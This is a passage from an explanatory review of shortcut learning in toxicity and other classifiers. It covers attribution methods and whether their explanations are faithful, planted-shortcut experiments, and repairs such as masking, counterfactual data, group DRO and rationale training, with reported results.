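3. Using the existing test set, compare the false positive rates on harmless comments with and without each suspected cue. This requires no new labels, but other differences between the comments may explain a gap.
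4. For the three or four cues with the largest gaps, write about 30 pairs of harmless comments that differ only in the cue, along with some equally awkward edits as a control. If none of the 30 pairs changes label, the true rate of such changes on similar comments is probably below 10%, since a rate of 10% would produce no changes only about 4% of the time. Smaller shifts will show up in the scores.
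5. Write matching toxic comments that contain the same cues, to make sure that a classifier with few false alarms is not simply flagging very little.
6. If retraining is possible, leave out one whole source at a time. This takes the most computing time, but it can reveal a dependence on cues that nobody thought to test.

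## What can explanations of a classifier's decisions show?

Minimal edits and functional tests work only for cues that somebody already suspects. Attribution methods estimate how much each word of a comment, or each region of a picture, contributed to the classifier's score, so they might help a developer notice an unsuspected cue. This sometimes works in experiments with planted shortcuts, but the result depends on the method, the classifier and what the developer expects to find.

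### Four methods on a five-word sentence

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "My gay neighbor is annoying" a score of 0.85, and only "gay" and "annoying" affect the score. With neither word, the score is 0.05. With only "annoying" it is 0.25, and with only "gay" it is 0.35.

The simplest method is to delete one word at a time. Deleting "gay" lowers the score by 0.60, and deleting "annoying" lowers it by 0.50. These drops add up to 1.10, but the two words together raise the score by only 0.80. The totals differ because 0.30 of the score appears only when both words are present, and each deletion removes all of it.

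Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME deletes random sets of words from a comment and records the classifier's score for each shortened version. It then fits a simple model that adds up one weight for every word present, giving more influence to versions close to the original. If each deleted word halves a version's influence, fitting the model to all 32 versions of the sentence gives weights of 0.50 for "gay" and 0.40 for "annoying".

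SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts with no words and adds them one by one. A word's value is the average change in the score when it arrives, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of the other words, and f(S) is the expected score when only the words in S are known. In half of the orders "gay" comes before "annoying" and adds 0.30. In the other half it comes after and adds 0.60, so its value is 0.45. The value of "annoying" is 0.35, and the two add up to exactly 0.80.

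Integrated gradients use the inside of the network instead of deletions. A gradient measures how fast the score changes as one input number changes slightly. It can mislead when the score has levelled off: if the score rises as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, even though the input made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for missing input, to the actual input x:

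IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, let g and a rise from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), with a score of 0.05 + 0.30g + 0.20a + 0.30ga. The gradient for g is 0.30 + 0.30a, which averages 0.45 along the path.

| Word | Deleting only this word | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| annoying | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
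| my, neighbor, is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods put "gay" first, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. SHAP's averaging gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

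Explanation methods can differ widely on real sentences. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a film review in which one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest and a fourth gave it a middling score, all for the same BERT classifier. A developer could not have told from these scores whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

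### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the classifier reached its decision. Researchers often confuse the two. They usually measure plausibility by how much an explanation overlaps with human rationales, as in *HateXplain*.

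Suppose a classifier gives "Gay people are vermin" a score of 0.90, "Gay people are punctual" 0.88 and "Tall people are vermin" 0.10. An explanation that highlights "vermin" in the first sentence is plausible, because annotators would mark that word, but it is unfaithful, because replacing the word barely changes the score. A faithful explanation would highlight "gay", which would look wrong to people but would show a developer the shortcut. A developer who chooses an attribution method because it agrees with human rationales may therefore choose one that hides the shortcut.

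Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted and would make fewer mistakes, though the highlights would reveal nothing about the classifier's reasoning.

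A more direct check is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the score falls. But deleting words can leave a broken sentence, which can change the score by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that such tests could not separate the effects of odd inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a shortcut, because they then know in advance which cue the explanation should highlight.

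### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% by copying some of the items, inserting made-up tokens into the copies and setting the copies' labels to match the tokens. In the simplest version, one token indicated the label. In another, a token indicated the label only if a second one was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label. Real shortcuts can be just as elaborate. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews have learned to ignore most of a review that contains a phrase like "3 out of 10".

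The team then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new items whose labels depended only on the tokens, the classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. An attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens in the toxicity data. It covers BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

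| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 37% | 54% | 56% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 69% | 50% | 47% | 100% | 71% | 78% |
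| LIME, 3,000 shortened versions | 100% | 59% | 78% | 100% | 85% | 66% |

The best method for BERT, measuring the size of the gradient, was close to the worst for the LSTM. It was also the crudest method. It fails when the score has levelled off, which integrated gradients were designed to handle, and it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Sensible mathematical properties evidently don't guarantee that a method will find a shortcut. A small change, averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its overall size, reduced the BERT figures from about 99% to between 41% and 46%.

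Bastings and colleagues recommend using the size of the gradient when someone suspects that BERT relies on a simple combination of words. Their evidence comes from one training run per setting, and they did not test SHAP. The low figures understate how useful the explanations are, because a developer who reads many of them will probably notice if the same strange token comes first in two comments out of five. But the tokens were made up and predicted the label perfectly. A word like "football" would attract less attention, and highlights alone would not show that the order of two words mattered.

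### Finding a cue nobody suspects

Early arguments for explanations relied on such discoveries. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheist group. The classifier was only 57% accurate on religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out posts (89%) but higher on the websites (69%). Crowd workers who compared the two classifiers' explanations usually picked the one that did better on the websites, even though its held-out accuracy was lower.

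Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to recognize wolves by the snow in the background. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its decisions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The ten decisions included a misclassified husky on snow and a misclassified wolf without snow, which were strong hints even without explanations. No students saw a good classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones or only made them more suspicious.

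Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included that comparison. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the network's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. For networks trained without the cue, adding it had this effect less than 10% of the time.

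When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps of the pictures usually highlighted the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. Maps from clean networks also highlighted the tag. For the dog photographs, the team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. With plain gradients, the reliant network's maps scored 0.71 and the clean network's scored 0.76, so a developer who saw a bright patch over the tag could easily have rejected a sound classifier.

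The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, the researchers tested a method that measures reliance on a concept they choose, and one that lists the training pictures that most influenced a decision. The table gives median ratings.

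| Explanation | Clean classifier, users not told | Reliant classifier, users not told | Reliant classifier, users told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the classifier that relied on them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for users who had not been warned. This slightly overstates the result, because heat maps and concept scores lowered those users' median rating of that classifier by a point. But a rating of 3 indicates only doubt, and a company could easily release a classifier despite its reviewers' doubts.

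Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain useful information even if people cannot see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. On new networks, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on pictures without the cue. However, it had learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut. A developer with one classifier and an unknown cue has no such examples, so the result supports building better tools but not trusting the existing ones.

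Two later papers try to present the information in a form that people can use more easily. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a decision to specific regions of individual training images, and reports that this reveals patch-like shortcuts that ordinary heat maps miss. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) combines explanations from many sound recordings. Its program keeps the moments that most affected the classifier's decisions, has six audio models describe them, and uses a language model to summarize the descriptions that recur.

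The program named three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, including laughter as a sign of applause, without being told which cues to look for. It described the fourth, wind as a sign of birdsong, only as "continuous sound". For a fifth pair of sounds, dogs and clocks, the classifier had not learned the shortcut, and the program did not report one. This is good evidence that pooled explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue. However, sounds that occur at separate moments are relatively easy to isolate, and a person must still decide whether the cue is legitimate.

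### Explanations of posts about different groups

Some moderation tools show reviewers which words led to a flag, so it matters whether these highlights are equally good for posts about different groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) scored how highly each attribution method ranked the words that annotators had marked in *HateXplain*, separately for eight target groups. For BERT with integrated gradients, the average score was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. The paper reports the largest gap as 0.08, although these two scores differ by 0.11.

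With SHAP, the differences between groups were not statistically significant for the same BERT classifier. Talukdar and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa partly on the human rationales, and its gaps were smaller. They cite its non-significant SHAP result as a sign of improvement, but that is weak support because plain BERT's SHAP result was not significant either.

These scores measure plausibility. A low score for posts about refugees could mean that the classifier relies on words the annotators ignored, which would suggest a shortcut. It could also mean that the attributions are less accurate for those posts, or that annotators marked fewer words in them, since even a random ranking scores lower when fewer words are marked. Only changing the words would show which of these is the cause.

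Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar difference between the methods in a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. SHAP attributed the classifier's decisions mainly to a few explicit words, while integrated gradients attributed them to many words. Dhara and Sheth suggest that the classifier wrongly flagged some political comments because it relied too heavily on single words. This is plausible, but they did not edit the comments to test it, and the choice of explanation method could have made the classifier appear to rely on single words.

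### Internal features and stated reasons

Word attributions cannot easily show a cue such as topic or tone, so some researchers look for shortcuts in a model's internal features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test in which a classifier learns to recognize professions from data with only male professors and female nurses. The researchers find the features most closely linked to gender, set them to zero and check whether the classifier still recognizes professions in balanced data. They find those features by training a probe to predict gender, so they must already know which cue to look for. The retention score that Fomin used for safety filters requires several datasets but no suspected cue.

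A language model can also write out a reason for its decision. Because this reason is a full sentence, it can look even more informative than the words *HateXplain*'s annotators highlighted to explain their decisions. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output. It adds that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that training a program to write explanations from human examples makes its explanations plausible but does nothing to make them faithful.

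In Wang and Song's HateCheck experiment, one of the reasons Hy4 Preview gave for its labels was clearly incomplete. The model attributed a hostile sentence about women to personal dislike but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Both versions express dislike, so the difference in labels must come from the change of target group, which the stated reason left out.

A language model's stated reason for a flag is weak evidence of the cue it used. The reason is somewhat stronger evidence if the model writes it before the label, because it can then influence the label, but an unmentioned cue could still have influenced both. A tester can check a stated reason by replacing the words it cites and seeing whether the label changes, then separately doing the same for any suspicious word it does not mention.

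Language models may be more useful for suggesting shortcuts in other classifiers. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposed patterns in the training data, and later steps tested them. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model's proposals without those tests, BERT's lowest accuracy on any group of comments rose to only 65.1%, compared with 71.8% for the tested patterns. However, the result without tests varied widely between training runs.

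### From an explanation to a test

Explanations are good for suggesting cues that a classifier may rely on, and the choice of items to explain matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose that 1% of harmless comments contain a certain word, and that a classifier wrongly flags 40% of those comments but only 2% of the others. If a developer reads explanations for 50 random harmless comments, there is a 61% chance that none of the comments contains the word, in which case the explanations cannot reveal this shortcut. However, about 17% of the harmless comments that the classifier flags contain the word, so a sample of 50 of these would include about eight with the word.

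Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest choosing items whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible. They describe a limit that applies however the items are chosen. If a classifier labels every brownish photograph "retro", no single region of the picture is responsible, so highlighting regions cannot reveal the cue. The same is true of the length of a comment, the house style of a news agency and the compression of an image file, so a classifier may still rely on a shortcut when no highlight looks suspicious.

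If the same word stands out in several of the eight false alarms, the developer can test whether the classifier relies on it. Thirty pairs of comments that differ only in that word would give much better evidence than eight more explanations would.

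## Can the reliance on shortcuts be removed?

Developers can often make a classifier rely less on a cue they have identified by changing its training data, its training objective or the words it attends to. They rarely remove the reliance completely, and the repaired classifier often does worse on data like its original training set. It may also have started relying on a different shortcut.

### Rebalancing and masking

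The most direct remedy is to break the link between the cue and the label in the data. In the toxicity example at the start, identity terms appeared in 95% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 training comments, half of them toxic, only 250 harmless ones contain a term and only 250 toxic ones lack one. Identity terms stop predicting the label if each of these 500 comments counts 19 times as much in training as each of the others. But the 500 comments then carry half the total weight, and a large network can memorize them.

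Collecting new harmless examples avoids this problem, but when Dixon and colleagues added such examples to their Wikipedia comments, the differences in false positive rates fell by only 29%.

Another option is to hide the suspect words during training. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, trained BERT on hate speech data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and tested each classifier on all four platforms. They listed the 200 word pieces most strongly associated with hate across the platforms. Two annotators then picked out ordinary identity words, such as "Muslim" and "women", and other words with no obvious connection to hate, such as "people" and "RT" (retweet).

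The researchers either deleted these words from the training data or masked them by replacing them all with the same placeholder. The table shows the Twitter-trained classifiers' false positive rates on posts with identity words.

| Tested on | Ordinary training | Identity words deleted | Identity words masked | Other suspect words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 11.0% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 13.8% |
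| Reddit | 29.9% | 17.5% | 12.6% | 37.5% |
| Gab | 41.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 48.8% |
| Stormfront | 40.2% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 54.2% |

Masking identity words lowered this rate more than deleting them did in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that this is because, if a developer deletes "Muslims" from a hateful post, the classifier can learn to associate hate with the neighboring words. If the developer replaces the word with a placeholder, the classifier can associate hate with the placeholder instead, which never appears in the posts it later classifies.

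Masking also lowered macro F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations, by about 1 to 5 points for the Twitter classifiers. The false positive rates don't measure whether the masked classifiers missed more hatred against these groups, but the lower F1 makes this plausible.

Deleting words like "people" and "RT" made the Twitter classifiers worse on harmless posts with identity words, perhaps because the classifiers then relied more on the identity words. This result is an average of three training runs that differed considerably, and the same deletion had no consistent effect on classifiers for the other platforms.

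### Edited training examples

Minimally edited texts can be used both to test a classifier and to train it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Every word a worker leaves alone appears in both the original and the edited review, which have opposite labels, so the word cannot predict the label by itself. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one, but neither word did so after the team added the edited versions.

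BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on 3,400 unedited reviews, it was 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% accurate. The two training sets were the same size, but the one with edited reviews took more work to produce. Each edit took about five minutes, while film reviews that already have a star rating take almost no work to collect.

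Edits teach a classifier only about the cues that people chose to change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. If the editor makes "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", the word "two" appears with both labels. The classifier may then learn to ignore numbers and fail when another editor changes "two" to "three".

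In one mathematical model, a linear classifier receives several good cues and a set of shortcuts with the same total strength as those cues. Training on edited examples harms the classifier overall if the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the good cues' combined strength (measured by squares).

The same problem appeared in real edits of SNLI sentence pairs. RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words was 79% accurate on new edits of that kind, but 55% accurate on edits that changed a negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, it was 69% accurate on the negation edits. Training on a wider range of edits improved accuracy on MNLI, which is more varied than SNLI.

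The benefit also depended on the amount of data and the model. Edited pairs helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. In another comparison, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary pairs, while the stronger RoBERTa did worse with the edited ones (70.0% compared with 73.8%). Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that edited pairs had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

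Editing training examples can strengthen a shortcut. Workers often created contradictions by adding words like "not", so negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 56% after training with edits and 63% after training without them.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether examples with edited identity and gender words would make hate speech and sexism classifiers treat those words as signs of abuse. The table shows their results for BERT on tweets containing such words and on HateCheck.

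| Test | Harmless items flagged, without and with edits | Harmful items missed, without and with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36%, 43% | 44%, 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16%, 37% | 64%, 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24%, 8% | 35%, 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32%, 49% | 57%, 41% |

Sen and colleagues describe the extra false positives as unintended bias. However, misses also fell, so the classifiers may simply have become more likely to flag any post. The measure d′ shows how well a classifier tells harmful posts from harmless ones, separately from its overall tendency to flag. On tweets, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 for hate speech and from about 0.6 to 0.8 for sexism. The edits therefore seem to have made the classifiers better at telling tweets apart, and a higher threshold might have avoided the extra false positives.

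The hate speech classifier improved in both respects on HateCheck. Most of the hate speech edits changed words that express emotion, which may be why the classifier learned to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can also keep the data and change the training objective. Suppose that 1% of harmless comments contain an identity term. Classifier A wrongly flags 40% of these and 2% of the rest, while classifier B wrongly flags 8% and 5%, respectively. A's overall false positive rate is 2.4% and B's is 5.0%, so A does better under an objective that averages over all comments, but B does better under one that counts only the group with the highest false positive rate.

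This is the idea of group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average penalty on the training items in group g. Each group is a combination of a label and a suspected cue, such as contradictions without a negation.

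The team tested the method on photographs of water birds and land birds, where the suspected cue was the background; on celebrity portraits sorted by hair color, where it was the person's gender; and on MNLI, where it was negation. The last two columns of the table show the method combined with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example.

| Task | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, average | Group DRO stopped early, worst group |
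|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, the method made almost no difference on two of the tasks. The networks had memorized their training data, so the penalty was close to zero in every group and the new objective had nothing to correct. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird photographs showed a water bird on land, so memorizing that group was easy. With early stopping but without group DRO, accuracy on the worst group of birds fell to 6.7%.

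Retraining only the last layer of a network, an approach associated with Kirichenko and colleagues, takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. The developer trains the classifier as usual, freezes the earlier layers, and fits new weights for the last layer on a smaller set of items with equal numbers from each group. The weight on an identity term might then fall from 3 to 0.2, while the weight on an attack rises from 1 to 3.

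Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned to represent attacks. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the networks had learned nothing usable from the more complex cues, so new weights in the last layer would not have helped. The method raised the accuracy of *UNMASK*'s toxicity classifiers on the group they classified least accurately, but it did not help on MNLI.

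Both methods require the developer to know which group each item belongs to, at least in the balanced set. A word list can find comments with identity terms, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on those terms, and a news agency's house style is harder to capture in a list. Even knowing the groups isn't always enough. Fomin tried similar remedies on safety filters, using the known source of each prompt, but they did not close the gap on unfamiliar datasets.

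### Training attention on human rationales

If annotators mark the words that justify a label, a developer can train the classifier to attend to those words. The training objective becomes

L = L_c + λ · L_r,

where L_c is the usual penalty for wrong labels, L_r grows as the network's attention weights move away from the human rationale, and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. As well as training classifiers to attend to the words in each text's human rationale, they trained classifiers to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the rationale where possible. They tested BERT and DeBERTa on sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something).

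Guidance often improved accuracy, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples, but random words often helped about as much as human rationales. When classifiers were trained on HateXplain, neither random words nor rationales improved performance on other hate speech datasets. When the classifiers' attention moved towards the rationales, SHAP's estimates of which words mattered did not shift in the same way. Either the decisions had changed little or SHAP could not detect the change.

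The team suspected that guidance acts as noise that prevents a network from memorizing its data. To test this, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing. Unguided networks began to memorize the labels, while those guided by random words or human rationales did not.

Human rationales did have an advantage when the team added a strong shortcut. In up to three quarters of 500 film reviews, they changed the punctuation so that positive reviews used exclamation marks and negative ones used question marks. The table gives macro F1 with three quarters of the reviews changed, for one way of calculating L_r in each model.

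| Model and guidance | Punctuation matches the label | Ordinary punctuation | Punctuation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The random words never included the planted punctuation marks, so the advantage of human rationales cannot come merely from directing attention away from those marks. The rationales evidently helped BERT learn which words express sentiment. But when the punctuation contradicted those words, BERT's predictions still matched the punctuation almost every time. With some other ways of calculating L_r, human rationales had little or no advantage.

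Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, report much larger gains. On HateXplain's stricter measure of overlap with human highlights, their classifier scored 0.54, compared with 0.22 for the best earlier model. They compared it with earlier models and with versions trained at different strengths of guidance, including none, but did not test whether guiding it toward random words would have improved its classifications just as much.

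The gain in overlap is also less informative than it looks, because the team measured it on attention weights they had trained to match such highlights. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT. Subgroup AUC was lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.76, but other measures of bias improved, so the effect on fairness was mixed.

A classifier can also use highlighted words more directly. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) gave each word a toxicity score, trained partly on human highlights, and used the highest one as the score of the whole comment. Its false positive rate was 12%, compared with 33% for BERT trained only on comment labels, but it missed 10% of toxic comments, up from 4%. Overall, d′ improved modestly, from 2.2 to 2.5. The classifier still learned odd cues. It gave "nt" in the misspelled word "magnificient" a very high toxicity score, perhaps because "ignorant"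 and "arrogant" end the same way.

### When the labels are biased

All these methods try to predict the existing labels better, which does not help if the labels are the problem. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using the Founta dataset, whose annotators had treated African American English as a sign of abuse.

One method trained RoBERTa together with a simple classifier whose only input was the estimated dialect. The simple classifier accounted for what dialect could predict, which encouraged RoBERTa to learn the rest. After training, the team discarded the simple classifier. Other methods kept only a third of the tweets, such as those hardest for a classifier to label, on the assumption that easy examples contain the most shortcuts.

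The team also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a toxic tweet harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average.

The table shows the false positive rates on tweets in the dialect. It also shows the share of tweets flagged in a separate collection, written by users who had reported their race.

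| Training | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| With the dialect-only classifier | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

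Neither the dialect-only classifier nor the selection of hard tweets reduced the racial difference more than discarding tweets at random. If annotators wrongly labeled a friendly tweet toxic, a classifier must call it toxic to match the label, whatever cue it uses, until someone corrects the label.

The corrections were crude. GPT-3 sometimes replaced the n-word with "guy", so a tweet could be judged harmless because it had lost a slur rather than because its dialect had changed. Zhou and colleagues warn against using this method in practice and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect. The corrected classifier's F1 on the original test labels fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but those labels contain the same bias, so part of the drop may come from reducing that bias in the classifier.

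### The cost of removing a useful cue

Even a successful repair usually creates some errors. In the toxicity example, a classifier repaired to flag attacks and ignore identity terms does better on the new platform but scores five points lower on the company's original test, where identity terms usually predicted the correct label. A company that judges the repair by that test will reject it.

Reducing reliance on shortcuts can also cause more errors than it prevents on real data. Zhou and colleagues used the same method as for dialect to reduce reliance on swear words, slurs and identity terms together. The false positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 45%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. Based on their figures, the test set contained at most about 250 harmless tweets with swear words. The method therefore prevented at most about 50 false positives on such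 tweets, while total errors rose by nearly 500.

Many swear words in that dataset appear in abusive tweets, so removing their influence discards useful evidence. Tasawong and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted the effect of suspicious words from WildGuard's scores, which raised precision but lowered recall. It would be better to teach the classifier when a swear word is harmless, which requires examples of harmless swearing.

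### Larger models and written policies

Most of these repairs involve small networks trained on a single dataset, and more capable models can make them less necessary. In the punctuation experiment, DeBERTa without guidance did better on ordinary reviews than BERT did with human rationales. But DeBERTa scored only 0.05 on reversed punctuation, which shows that it still relied on the shortcut whenever one was present. A better model can learn the intended cue and still give the shortcut more weight.

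A general language model can instead classify posts according to a written policy. Because it isn't trained on a moderation dataset, it doesn't learn that topics like football predict abuse in a particular dataset. A policy can also state distinctions that labels convey only indirectly, for example that quoting a slur to report abuse is allowed. If the policy is wrong, changing a sentence takes far less work than relabeling thousands of posts.

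Recent results suggest that giving a model a rule does not ensure that the model applies it. In Wang and Song's 2026 experiment, giving the models a definition of hate speech barely reduced their tendency to miss hatred against women. Instructions can also cause errors, as when Fomin's security-analyst prompt made Llama 3.1 flag far more harmless requests.

Increasing model size also helps more in some settings than in others, as the Qwen3Guard results in romanized Hindi showed. A new model or policy therefore needs the same tests as a retrained classifier.

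### How to check a repair

A developer should compare the old and new classifiers on items not used in the repair. If the test includes edited sentences, they should come from a different person or language model than the edits used for training, because the classifier may have learned the first writer's habits. It is best to repeat the repair with several random seeds, since one lucky run can look like a success.

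The comparison should also use thresholds at which both classifiers miss the same share of harmful items. Suppose the old classifier flags 20% of harmless comments that mention an identity term and misses 10% of toxic ones, while the new one flags 8% and misses 25%. The developer should lower the new classifier's threshold until it also misses 10%. If it then flags 19% of the harmless comments, the repair has achieved little more than raising the old classifier's threshold would have.

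A developer can also compare a fix with an arbitrary change of the same size. If masking 50 identity words reduces false positives, the developer can mask 50 equally common words chosen at random to see whether they fall as much. Without such controls, the gains from attention training would have looked like proof that human rationales work, and the smaller racial difference from some filtering methods would have looked like a success.

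Testing only the repaired cue can miss a move to another one. When Zhou and colleagues reduced reliance on swear words alone, the false positive rate on tweets with ordinary identity terms rose from 10% to 14%. The replacement may also be a close relative of the original cue. Suppose that a developer masks "gay" during training and measures how much two edits to harmless comments raise the score:

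| Edit | Rise in score before the repair | Rise in score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| "tall" to "gay" | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| "street party" to "Pride parade" | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Testing only the first edit would suggest that the repair had worked, so the developer should search the new classifier's false alarms for suspicious cues from scratch.

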